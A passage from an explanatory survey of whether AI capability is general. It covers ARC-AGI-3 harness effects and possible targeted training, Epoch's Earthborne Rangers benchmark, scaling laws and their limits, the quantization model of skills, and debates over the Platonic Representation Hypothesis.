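Better handling of context clearly matters. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Bigio and Sanders report that the official setup discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the history grew long, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. When they kept the reasoning and condensed the history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI benefits from high scores, but ARC Prize found an effect of similar size in its own tests of Astra.

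The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% can't be due to a better harness, since all those models used the bare one. But newer models might work better within its restrictions because they write more useful notes. ARC Prize found that Astra's notes recorded objects, rules and plans in a compact shorthand it made up as it played. Note-taking might also explain why Astra did better on the Standard harness with no private reasoning than with a little. Without private reasoning, a model may do more of its reasoning in the visible reply, which the harness keeps.

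Targeted training is harder to rule out. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so it could have trained the model on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a useful check called Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It beat Fable 5 by about ten points on ARC-AGI-3 but only tied with it on Witness. On a Witness game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. On another game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8.

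Guanghan Ning, who built Witness, said that this pattern fits training on data from the same genre. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that a bad result on one unusual game could be an isolated regression, and that Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite trailing far behind overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved on Witness overall, though by far less than on ARC-AGI-3. Their positions are therefore quite close. Some of the improvement carried over to games that Anthropic could not have seen, but much of it did not.

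A specialised system can do well on ARC-AGI-3 without being good at much else. Some researchers built a harness for Opus 4.6 around three of the public games and then tried it on others. With the harness, the model's score rose from 0.0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0.0% on another. In the 2026 ARC Prize competition, a purpose-built system from Tufa Labs scored 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3, according to Faisal. That score can't be ranked against Astra's, because the competition uses different private games and its own limits on computing.

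The best evidence for general ability is that Astra succeeded on private games in few actions. With the Provider Adapter, it took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Kamradt, quoted in OpenAI's announcement, called this a step change in how efficiently the model learns to handle new environments.

Astra's efficiency is a limited measure of learning, because the score counts only actions in the new game and leaves out any practice on similar games during training. A person who had played thousands of puzzle games would also need fewer moves in the next one. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of Astra's efficiency comes from such practice without knowing what the company trained it on. ARC Prize describes the result as meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that Astra is an artificial general intelligence. It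 notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

### Learning a board game by playing it

EBR-bench, Epoch AI's test of learning from experience, uses a very different game, Earthborne Rangers. In this little-known board game, played mostly with cards, the player explores a wilderness and pursues objectives. Epoch chose it because models were unlikely to have memorised it and because it requires little spatial reasoning. In the current version of the test, a model plays the opening section ten times, taking notes as it goes, and only the better of its last two playthroughs counts. The model has to discover what the 21 objectives are.

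Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) initially reported in July that models' scores stayed roughly flat even over 30 playthroughs, far below the 20 objectives an expert human achieved. Damage in the game removes cards from the player's deck, and a day ends when the deck runs out. The expert lost about 0.6 cards a round, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 each lost 2.1, and random play lost 3.5. The models also tried few decks, although the choice of deck can double the maximum score. Written advice from an experienced player raised their scores by only 2 to 3.5 objectives, though a more detailed guide later helped more.

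Epoch took these results as evidence that models were still fairly limited by their training data. The inference was reasonable but indirect, because Epoch didn't know what that data contained. Epoch had also looked for a game at which models started out weak, which is the kind of selection that worried Burnham.

Results improved sharply within three months. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that, since Astra's release, frontier models have averaged above the median human and occasionally matched the best, based on a comparison with 13 people who played under similar conditions. Part of Astra's success came from a single card that let it avoid much of the game's difficulty. It achieved a perfect score on more than half its attempts this way, according to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a page listing the reports of one of the benchmark's researchers. The best human player had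 used the same card. Epoch then banned the card to measure a wider range of play. Discovering the trick was still a form of learning, and earlier models had used the card without exploiting it fully.

To measure learning separately, Epoch compares a model's normal score with its score when it gets only two playthroughs, both of which count. In July, the difference was zero or negative. By October, in one version of the test, Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, and other leading models gained two or three. Familiarity with similar games can't easily explain these gains, because it would help in the short runs too. The gains could still come from developers training models to keep better notes during long tasks, but that skill would be useful for many tasks besides this board game.

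The gains may understate what models can learn. Generality Labs, an auditor hired by Epoch AI, found that the first version of the test didn't show all the models could do. The models' notes filled up with irrelevant anecdotes, so the auditor suggested making the models reorganise them regularly. Epoch AI declined because it considers keeping good notes part of the ability it wants to measure.

Epoch also plots scores on the game against the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single capability score it estimates from many benchmarks. The plot is close to the comparison Burnham proposed, and it shows which models play better or worse than their general capability would predict.

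Models have improved at other games over the same period. Months before October 2026, they could barely beat Slay the Spire, a popular card game. Epoch AI reports that they now win more than 90% of games at its easiest setting and up to 20% at its hardest. Sol also beat a randomised challenge in the sequel, which came out after the cutoff for Sol's training data. A shared ability would produce simultaneous progress on such different games, but so would training on many kinds of game, so these gains do not settle Burnham's question.

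### Jagged profiles and a general factor

Performance can be so jagged that a model succeeds at very hard tasks but fails at ones people find easy. OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, yet the model scored 7.8% on games that ordinary people can finish.

Some of this jaggedness came from the test conditions. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, about 35 points above Sol in the official setup. When Sol could keep its earlier reasoning, the gap shrank to about ten points. A test setup that suits some tasks better than others may similarly distort any comparison between a model's strong and weak subjects.

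In the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, the ARC Prize Foundation argues that models reason well only where they have enough knowledge of the subject and their answers can be checked exactly during training, whereas human reasoning isn't tied to subject knowledge in this way. On this view, a model's strengths and weaknesses depend largely on what developers have paid to train it to do, as they would in the contingent world. Astra's later success is consistent with this, because a program can also check answers in ARC-AGI-3 games, and developers can build more games like them.

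A jagged profile is compatible with a strong general factor, because the factor describes only how models differ from one another. A weakness that all models share lowers a benchmark's average score but leaves the factor unchanged. For example, Sol scored 83.0% on FrontierMath Tier 4 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, while Astra scored 97.6% and 62.7%. Both profiles are jagged, but Astra is ahead on both tests, as we would expect if there were a single general ability. The evidence against a single factor comes from reversals, where the model that is better overall does worse on a particular task. Opus 5 did worse than Opus 4.8 on the unusual Witness game, for instance, and Burnham's "Claudiness" component summarises a pattern of such reversals. They have only a small effect on most tables of scores.

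A strong general factor therefore gives some reason to expect the better of two models to also do better on an unfamiliar task, provided the task resembles the benchmarks used to derive the factor. It is much less useful for predicting either model's score. Sol's success in mathematics would not have led anyone to predict its score of 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, because the score depends on the benchmark's average, which nobody knows until some models have been tested.

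## Can scale explain improvement across tasks?

A single cause could raise scores on many tests even if nobody could predict how high any one score would go. Scale is the strongest candidate. Developers train a language model on one objective, predicting the next piece of text, and the model makes fewer prediction errors when they use more computation and data. Because the text covers almost everything people write about, the model improves at many tasks at once.

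The best-known argument for relying on scale is "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton argued that general methods that improve with more computing power, above all search and learning, have repeatedly beaten methods that build in human knowledge of a subject. His examples include chess, go, speech recognition and computer vision. He called the lesson bitter because researchers had put years of work into the less successful methods.

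Sutton's essay is about methods rather than abilities. Search and learning won at chess and at go in separate programs, and neither program helped with speech recognition. So Sutton could be right about how to make progress even if progress on one task does nothing for another. Language models are better evidence for a shared cause, because a single training run changes their performance on every task.

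### From computation to loss

Training loss is the average error a model makes when it predicts the next piece of text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed that it falls predictably as models grow. The most widely used formula for this, which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues popularised in 2022, is

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the loss.
- E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, since nobody can predict text perfectly.
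- N is the number of parameters in the model, and D is the amount of text it trains on.
- A and B set how much loss comes from the model's limited size and from its limited data.
- a and b set how quickly those two parts shrink as N and D grow.

Researchers train a series of small models, fit E, A, B, a and b to their losses, and use the formula to predict the loss of a larger model. Suppose a and b are both 0.3. Making the model ten times larger halves A/N^a, because 10^0.3 is about 2, but leaves B/D^b, the part due to limited data, unchanged. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so a developer with a hundred times as much computation can use ten times as many parameters and ten times as much text. This halves both terms. Each further halving of the loss above E takes another hundredfold increase in computation.

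The formula is hard to fit. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) recount in *Small-Scale Experiments* that Kaplan's group concluded that model size should grow much faster than data, so early language models had too little training text for their size. Hoffmann's group found that the two should grow at the same rate. Lourie, Cho and colleagues trained models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and found that the results depended heavily on settings such as the learning rate. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings for each size, they found no usable law. With 256, they could predict the losses of larger models accurately, though they warn that small errors compound in extrapolation. The formula therefore applies to well-tuned models, and a developer who tunes a model poorly could use more computation without getting the predicted loss.

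Lower loss should bring broad skills, because a model can't keep reducing its average error on varied text without learning a great many things. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that continuing the text "2534 + 7261 =" takes arithmetic, while continuing a conversation between two physicists takes physics.

### Reinforcement learning and computation at answer time

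The loss formula describes only pretraining. Developers now also use a lot of computation for reinforcement learning and for letting models reason at length before they answer, and the formula covers neither.

Reinforcement learning weakens the idea of a single objective. Extra computation in pretraining improves the model on whatever the text contains, while in reinforcement learning it goes into the skills exercised by the problems the developer chooses. In the experiments on transfer, the gains reached only some other skills. Sutton's lesson can still hold, since the method is general and benefits from computation, but how broadly the model improves now depends much more on which problems the developer collects.

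The same trained model can get different scores on a test depending on how much computation it uses to answer. For example, GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness depended heavily on how much reasoning effort the testers allowed.

The simplest way to use more computation at answer time is to make several attempts. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) at Apple let models make up to k attempts at each programming problem and counted a success if any attempt passed the tests. The success rate rose smoothly with k, and extra attempts helped more for models trained with more computation. A formula using training computation and k predicted held-out results to within about 3 percentage points on average. However, repeated attempts are useful only if there is a way to identify a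 correct one, and they may not behave like one long chain of reasoning.

### From loss to task scores

Forecasters usually predict a benchmark score from computation in two steps. They use computation to predict loss, then use loss to predict the score. There is some support for the second step, since several groups have found that models with the same loss tend to get similar scores, even if one is larger and the other trained on more text. According to *Small-Scale Experiments*, this holds as long as the models train on the same kind of data. It fails when the data differ, as in the experiment where models of equal size did well on whichever benchmark their training text suited.

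Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) checked how often the second step works in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They looked at how scores on 46 tasks from an earlier study changed as loss fell. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18, or 39%. On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped around, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then shot up.

Small changes in the experimental set-up could also alter the trend. Researchers compare models trained on different collections of text by measuring their loss on the same separate text. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, Lourie and colleagues found that switching this separate text from web pages to computer code changed which of two training collections looked better. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one study but improved steadily in another that used the same training text, possibly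 because the studies differed in details such as the number of answer choices.

The 39% figure leaves out some tasks that improve with scale, such as those on which scores stay flat and then shoot up. A forecaster who has seen only the flat part can't tell when scores will rise. Tasks on which scores get worse are a more serious problem for the idea that lower loss improves everything. The figure also depends on which tasks the earlier study included.

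The link is weak partly because loss is an average over all kinds of text. If 1% of the text is about chemistry, a model can lower its average loss considerably without learning any more chemistry. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) instead predicts scores from a model's losses on individual pieces of text. Its predictions for 66 tasks were on average 44% better than those of standard curves based on average loss. Some of that gain may come from replacing a fixed curve with a neural network that can fit many shapes. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that in machine translation, loss can even keep falling while the translations get worse.

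#### Replies to the 39% figure

Krajewski and colleagues replied that benchmark scores are predictable if researchers skip the loss and fit them directly to computation. Their formula for accuracy Q, a fraction between 0 and 1, is

−ln Q = G/C^g

where C is the computation used in training, and G and g are numbers fitted separately for each benchmark. Suppose that ten times as much computation halves −ln Q. A model that scores 6% would then have successors at 25%, 50%, 71% and 84%, each with ten times the computation of the one before. Progress is fast in the middle of the scale and slow near the top.

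Krajewski and colleagues trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on twelve well-known benchmarks. They fitted the formula to the smaller training runs and used it to predict runs with up to 6.7 times as much computation. The average error was 1.5 to 2 percentage points, compared with more than 4 for methods that predicted loss first. This is an improvement, but 6.7 times is a short extrapolation. They also left out runs that scored within five points of guessing, and they say that prediction is reliable only once a model passes a threshold that differs from task to task. So their results don't contradict the finding that performance on many tasks can't be predicted from small models.

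Another of their experiments bears more directly on whether scale is enough, because more computation improved only the skills that the models could learn from their training text. Their main models trained on a mixture of web text, code and mathematics. When they trained a second set only on C4, a collection of web pages, scores on eight general tests again followed the formula and rose well above chance, but scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance, even in models that used up to 6 × 10²¹ operations.

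van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) of Stanford tackled the flat part of the curve in *Hinted Scaling Laws*. A small model that scores zero on a hard test gives a forecaster nothing to extrapolate, so they made the test easier by showing the model part of a worked solution. On GSM8K, the school arithmetic test, models in one series scored close to zero until they had used about 10²² operations in training. When the researchers showed them the solution with half its words hidden, models with a thousandth of that computation scored above 7%.

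They then fitted one formula to scores at every model size and every level of help, and used it to predict how larger models would score without help. In the most striking case, they fitted it to models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations and predicted the GSM8K score of a model trained with a thousand times as much computation. The prediction was within 3 points of the true score of 25.9%, while an ordinary scaling law was 13 points too low. For this forecast, the help came from a stronger model that had seen the solution and influenced each word of the answer. Across several series of models and three tests, hints reduced the median prediction error from 21 points to 4.3. The main comparisons leave out cases where every model scored above zero without help, and ordinary forecasts would probably have done better in those cases.

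Testing with hints shows that small models can improve steadily at a task before their scores rise. Some of the sudden jumps that Lourie and colleagues counted as irregular may therefore reflect smooth underlying progress. But both replies rely on a separate curve for each benchmark. Twelve smooth curves with different slopes could come from one growing ability that raises scores on some tests sooner than on others, or from twelve abilities that all grow with computation.

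### Observational scaling laws

An earlier attempt to connect the benchmarks replaced loss with a few shared capabilities. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used nearly 100 public models instead of training their own. The main analysis covered 77 models from 21 families, such as the three sizes of Llama 2, before any training as assistants. The method has three steps:

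1. Condense each model's scores on standard benchmarks into a few principal components, which serve as its capabilities, S.
2. Within each family, relate capabilities to training computation: S = θ × log C + ν. The numbers θ and ν differ between families.
3. Relate the score on a new, more complicated task to S, with one curve for all families.

Three components explained about 97% of the variance in benchmark scores. The main one, which is close to an average of all the benchmarks, explained nearly 80%, and Ruan and colleagues describe the other two as reasoning and programming. Within each model family, the main component rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of computation, though many families have so few models that a straight line is easy to fit.

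The important claim is that model families differ only in how efficiently they turn computation into capability. Suppose one family reaches certain values of S with 10²² operations and another needs 10²³. Once the second family reaches those values, its model should match the first family's on every task, including tasks not used to estimate S. If this were exactly true, a forecaster would need to know only where a model stood on three dimensions, not how it was built.

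Ruan and colleagues tested three kinds of prediction, each time fitting curves to weaker models and checking them on stronger ones:

- They predicted scores on tasks where ability had seemed to appear suddenly in large models. Scores followed a smooth S-shaped curve, which they could fit using only models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.
- They predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent from models weaker than GPT-3.5. Programming ability mattered most for these tasks.
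- They predicted how much models would gain from writing out their reasoning, or from answering several times and taking the most common answer.

They report accurate predictions in all three cases, and they published their fitted curves so that others could check them on future models. The agent result is good evidence that some of what ordinary benchmarks measure carries over to a different kind of task. But like BenchPress, the method needs a model's scores on some benchmarks before it can predict its scores on others. All the models also predate o1, when most differences between models came from pretraining.

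### Separating size from capability

Kearns argues that the main component in such analyses is mostly a stand-in for model size. A large model scores higher on nearly everything, so any method that looks for what the scores have in common will find size first. The structured-capabilities model, which Kearns developed at Oxford, separates the two:

capability = w × log(size) + a part that size doesn't explain

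score = weighted sum of capabilities + error specific to the test

The number w differs between capabilities, so one can grow quickly with size and another slowly. The error term allows for quirks of a single test, such as confusing instructions.

Kearns fitted this structured model, with five capabilities, to the 4,395 open models and 19 tasks described earlier. In an ordinary factor analysis of the same scores, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance. In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. The factors also appeared at different model sizes, with simple counting first and tracking several moving objects last.

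The results don't support Kearns's conclusion that the single general factor was an illusion created by size. Another version of the analysis left size out and only applied a logit transform to the scores, after allowing for lucky guesses. Its three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as in the structured model. The transform therefore broke up the dominant factor, and adding size made hardly any difference. The analysis also allows factors to correlate, so a general factor could remain in those correlations.

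To test the model on unseen benchmarks, Kearns withheld each of the 19 tasks in turn and estimated the capabilities from the other 18. After fitting the withheld task to the lowest 80% of its scores, Kearns predicted the highest 20%. The errors below are average squared errors on the transformed scale, so they can't be read as percentage points:

| Method | Error on the highest scores |
|---|---|
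| Model size alone | 3.56 |
| Method of Ruan and colleagues | 1.47 |
| Structured-capabilities model | 1.16 |

The structured model did better than Ruan and colleagues' method on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference in average error could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). One task, about the timing of events, accounts for roughly 70% of that difference. The "unseen benchmarks" were also fairly familiar, since all 19 tasks are multiple-choice and come from the same collection.

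Models' scores on other tests predicted their performance on a task far better than their number of parameters did. Parameter count explained between 12% and 52% of the variance on individual tasks. But it is only part of scale. By the loss formula, a small model trained on a lot of text can beat a larger one trained on less, and Kearns had no measure of how much text each model was trained on. The gap between the two predictors therefore includes differences in the amount of data, its quality, and how developers trained the models.

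### Many skills behind one smooth curve

Even a perfect relationship between scale and loss wouldn't show that scale increases one ability. Michaud and colleagues proposed a model in which loss falls smoothly although everything a network learns is separate and all-or-nothing. It makes three assumptions:

1. Predicting text depends on many distinct skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. A network has either learned a quantum or it hasn't.
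2. Some quanta are more useful than others, and networks learn the most useful ones first.
3. The frequency with which text calls on a quantum follows a power law. The k-th most common one is needed with a probability proportional to 1/k^(α+1), where α is a positive number.

Take α = 1, so that the probability of needing skill k is 0.608/k². (The factor 0.608 makes all the probabilities add up to 1.) The most common skill is needed 61% of the time, the second 15% and the tenth 0.6%. Suppose each prediction needs one skill and costs 1 unit of loss if the model lacks it and nothing otherwise. A model that has learned the first n skills then has an average loss equal to the total probability of all the others, which is close to 0.608/n. If each skill takes up 1,000 parameters, the results are:

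| Parameters | Skills learned | Average loss | Has skill 15? | Has skill 50? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.058 | No | No |
| 20,000 | 20 | 0.030 | Yes | No |
| 40,000 | 40 | 0.015 | Yes | No |
| 80,000 | 80 | 0.0076 | Yes | Yes |

Each doubling of the model roughly halves the loss, even though the model has a collection of unrelated skills. Someone who saw only the losses might mistake these skills for one steadily growing ability. But performance on a test of skill 50 would stay at complete failure until it jumped to complete success. In general, the loss above its minimum is proportional to 1/n^α, so other values of α give steeper or flatter curves.

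The example would also produce a strong general factor. Larger models have every skill that smaller ones have, so they never score lower on any test, and the number of skills a model has learned determines its results on all of them. Yet that number isn't an ability the model uses to solve problems. The example falls between Burnham's two worlds. A developer can improve everything by scaling up, without a separate project for each skill, as in the deep world, but teaching the model one skill directly doesn't improve the others, as in the contingent world.

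Training data affects which skills a model learns next. Michaud and colleagues assume that a network needs a certain number of examples to learn a skill. If that number is 100 and the training set has a million examples, only the first 77 skills in the example above appear often enough to be learned. Rarer skills need more text, so learning twice as many skills takes four times as much data. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) adds that repeating the same text doesn't supply new rare skills, so a larger model gains less when fresh text is scarce. A developer can get a model to learn a rare skill sooner by collecting text that exercises it, which would explain why models did so well on benchmarks that their training text suited.

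#### Evidence for separate skills

Michaud and colleagues first checked that real neural networks can behave this way. They built an artificial problem with 500 subtasks, some far more frequent than others. Each subtask was to determine whether three particular digits contained an odd or even number of ones. The average loss fell smoothly as networks grew or trained on more data, while each subtask went from unlearned to learned quite suddenly. This shows that the mechanism works, but on data the researchers designed to meet their assumptions.

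The evidence from ordinary text is weaker. In the Pythia series of language models, loss followed a power law for the first six sizes, falling by about 6% with each doubling in size, but the seventh and largest model broke the trend. Some individual predictions improved abruptly at one size, as the theory suggests, though most improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues explain this by supposing that most predictions use many quanta, but gradual improvement in a single ability would produce much the same pattern.

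According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the theory predicts well how loss falls with model size but usually underestimates how quickly loss falls during training. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) offers a rival theory that doesn't need separate skills. It uses measurable statistics of the language to predict how quickly loss falls with more data, and reports a close match with experiments. A smooth scaling law is therefore compatible with one ability, with thousands of separate skills, and with theories that don't involve skills.

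Watching models learn provides more direct evidence. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested copies of models from four families, saved at intervals during pretraining, on 91 simple tasks. They recorded when each model passed a fixed accuracy on each task and compared the order between models. The rank correlations averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, even though the families had trained on different mixtures of text. Models learned copying first, then simple changes to words and finding facts in a passage, and finally multi-step arithmetic and harder reasoning. The order was no longer consistent when the researchers measured progress relative to each model's own best score.

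The quantization model predicts a shared order, but Liu and colleagues also found that the skills were not independent. Many of their tasks combined two simpler ones, such as turning "run" into "running" and then putting it in capitals. Models usually learned the combined task only after learning both parts. If larger skills are built this way, progress on a basic skill such as arithmetic can help with every task that uses it, without helping with translation or recognising sarcasm.

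## Do different models learn the same things?

Liu and colleagues found that language models from four families learned simple skills in much the same order. If the finished models also work the same way inside, that would suggest that common principles of learning lead different developers' models to the same solution. Similar scores can't show whether they do, because one pupil may solve a multiplication problem by counting and another by remembering the answer, and both get full marks. Researchers therefore compare what happens inside the networks.

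### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called a representation, and uses it to compute an answer. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that networks with different designs, objectives and training data are converging on a shared representation, a statistical model of the reality behind the data. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects, which correspond here to images and text.

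Two networks may use lists of different lengths and store the same information in different places, so comparing the numbers directly is useless. Huh and colleagues instead compared which inputs each network represents as similar. For each input, they found the k other inputs with the most similar representations in each network, called its k nearest neighbours, and calculated the fraction that the two networks shared. If k is 10 and the networks share three neighbours of a photo, that photo scores 0.3. The overall score, averaged over all n inputs, is 1 for identical networks and about k/(n − 1) for unrelated ones.

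The method can also compare a vision model with a language model, using Wikipedia images and their captions. The vision model processes only the images and the language model only the captions. The score shows whether images that are close together have captions that are close together.

Huh and colleagues tested 78 vision models and found that those that did well on a wide range of visual tasks were more alike than those that did badly. Language models that were better at predicting text also matched vision models more closely. The score in that comparison is the share of neighbours that two models have in common, and the highest was only 0.16. Unrelated networks would score about 0.01 on the 1,024 pairs in the test. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 counts as strong agreement.

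They propose three causes of convergence:

- Many tasks: fewer representations work for a thousand tasks than for ten, so broader training leaves models less room to differ.
- Larger capacity: if a best representation exists, a bigger network is more likely to come close to it.
- A preference for simple solutions: a big network could fit its data in many complicated ways, but training tends to find simple ones, and there are fewer of those.

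They also prove that convergence would happen in an idealised world where every event has exactly one image and one caption. They consider networks that learn to tell inputs that occur close together from inputs paired at random. With enough data, such a network represents inputs a and b with a similarity equal, apart from a constant, to

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

This is the logarithm of how many times more often a and b occur together than they would by chance. If two events occur together four times as often as they would by chance, the value is ln 4, or 1.39, whether the network learns from images or from captions. The proof fails when images and text carry different information. For example, Huh and colleagues acknowledge that no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech".

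### Disputes over the measurements

Critics have questioned both how to measure similarity and how much of it there is. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some measures rise with the size of the networks even if the networks have nothing in common. One of these is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs instead of just the nearest neighbours. According to Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, the average CKA after randomly mismatching the inputs is

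√(d₁ × d₂) / (n − 1)

where d₁ and d₂ are roughly the numbers of independent directions in which the two representations vary. With 1,024 inputs, two networks with 100 directions each would score 0.10 by chance, and two with 400 would score 0.39. Deeper networks have a further advantage, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks offer 144 chances of a lucky match, and two 40-layer networks offer 1,600.

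Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by repeatedly shuffling the captions, so that each image had the wrong one, and recalculating the best match each time. They counted only the part of the real score above the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores. With this correction, the correlation between language models' ability and their CKA with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. When similarity was measured by nearest neighbours instead, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks are becoming more alike in which inputs they place close together, but not in the overall arrangement or the exact distances.

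Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that even the neighbours match in detail between vision and language models. In a set of 1,024 images, the nearest neighbour of a photo of a car may be the only other car. With millions of images, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make. When they enlarged the set from 1,024 pairs to 15 million, the score for how well the ten nearest neighbours matched fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The score stayed stable when they increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the set. The two kinds of model therefore share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

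They also tested whether newer language models continued the upward trend, using 55 models in all. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, the newer models scored higher without matching vision models any more closely. The trend partly continued on HellaSwag and on predicting Wikipedia text, which are closer to what models do in pretraining. The vision models stayed the same, which may have limited how close the match could get. Still, the result suggests language models can improve a great deal without becoming more like vision models.

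Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept much higher scores in the largest sets, between 0.35 and 0.62. The language model pairs matter more for explaining benchmark scores, since most benchmarks compare language models with one another. However, language models also share much more training data with each other than with vision models.

Some of the disagreement comes from the measures used. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) joined all the inputs into a tree using the shortest possible links. More capable models agreed more on which inputs to link, but much less on how long the links were. The paper took this as evidence that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods. But Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the shared links joined an input to its nearest neighbour, so comparing the trees mostly repeats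 the comparison of nearest neighbours.

Shi and colleagues also found that the correction for chance can hide a real trend. In one family of language models, the correlation between size and CKA went from 0.68 to −0.85 after correction. This may be because the correction depends on the layers with the highest chance scores, which need not be the layers where the networks match best. When they used a fixed layer instead of the best match, the correction did not reverse the trend. Whether models converge in their overall arrangement is therefore still an open question, but their agreement on broad categories has held up in all these tests.

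### The no-free-lunch theorem

In 1996, David Wolpert proved that, averaged over all possible ways of sorting inputs into two classes, every learning method gets 50% of unseen examples right. Suppose a learner has seen that the first three inputs are all labelled "yes" and must guess the label of the fourth. Two sets of labels fit what it has seen, one with "yes" for the fourth input and one with "no", so any guess is right in one case and wrong in the other. This "no free lunch" theorem seems to rule out a general learner, and people often cite it to argue that each kind of problem needs its own method.

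Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, reply that almost all the problems in Wolpert's average are random noise, from which nothing can learn. They measure structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the data. A very short program can print a million alternating zeros and ones, but a million coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list. The chance of shortening a random string by even 20 digits is less than one in 500,000. By contrast, when Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of real datasets, including tables and images, most of the label sets became much shorter, even counting the size of the network.

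A general learner also needs to favour simple patterns, and neural networks seem to do so. Goldblum and colleagues rearranged tables of data about clicks and airline delays into the shape of images and trained vision networks on them. The networks learned to make useful predictions even though the tables had no visual structure. GPT-3, an early large language model, gave much higher probabilities to number sequences that simple formulas could produce than to more complex ones, and this bias was greater in stronger versions of the model. Untrained language models had a similar bias, so it comes at least partly from their design.

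A standard formula shows why this helps. With probability 1 − δ,

error on new examples ≤ error on training examples + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

where K is the number of binary digits needed to describe the rule that the network has learned, and n is the number of training examples. With a million examples and δ = 0.05, the error on new examples can exceed the training error by at most 1.9 percentage points if the rule takes 1,000 digits, and 5.9 points if it takes 10,000. A network with billions of parameters can therefore generalise well if its rule has a short description.

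But the formula assumes that new examples come from the same source as the training examples, so it would apply to next month's flights at the same airports but not to a different task. Goldblum and colleagues make a good case that one learning method can work on many problems, much as Sutton argued from history. They don't show that a network trained to predict delays would be any better at predicting clicks. A general preference for simplicity also doesn't determine how much data a particular skill needs, or guarantee that two networks will find the same simple rule.

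### Similar features inside different networks

An overall similarity score can't show which parts of two networks match. Researchers can test this by joining the early layers of one network to the later layers of another with a simple trained connection. Huh and colleagues describe a 2015 study in which this worked for vision networks trained on different collections of images, especially when they were joined at an early layer. Other researchers found "Rosetta neurons", individual units that respond to the same visual pattern in many different models. However, *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) notes that individual features match one to one only in part, even between vision networks that differ only in their random starting values.

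Language models are harder to compare this way because a single unit usually helps represent many unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to describe the model's activity at any moment as a combination of a few features from a large set. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that different language models arrange such features in similar ways. It first paired features that were active on the same text, so features without a counterpart had little influence on the result. *The Indra Representation Hypothesis for Multimodal Alignment* (2026) cites a study that found the same two-dimensional representation of whether a statement is true in language models of several sizes and families.

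Models with similar features may still reason differently. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, gave 800 problems to language models from eight families. They split each model's layers at the point where a simple classifier could first predict from the model's activity whether its answer would be right. The average similarity between models, measured by centered kernel alignment (CKA), was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. Usama and Chang conclude that the models process questions similarly but reach their answers differently.

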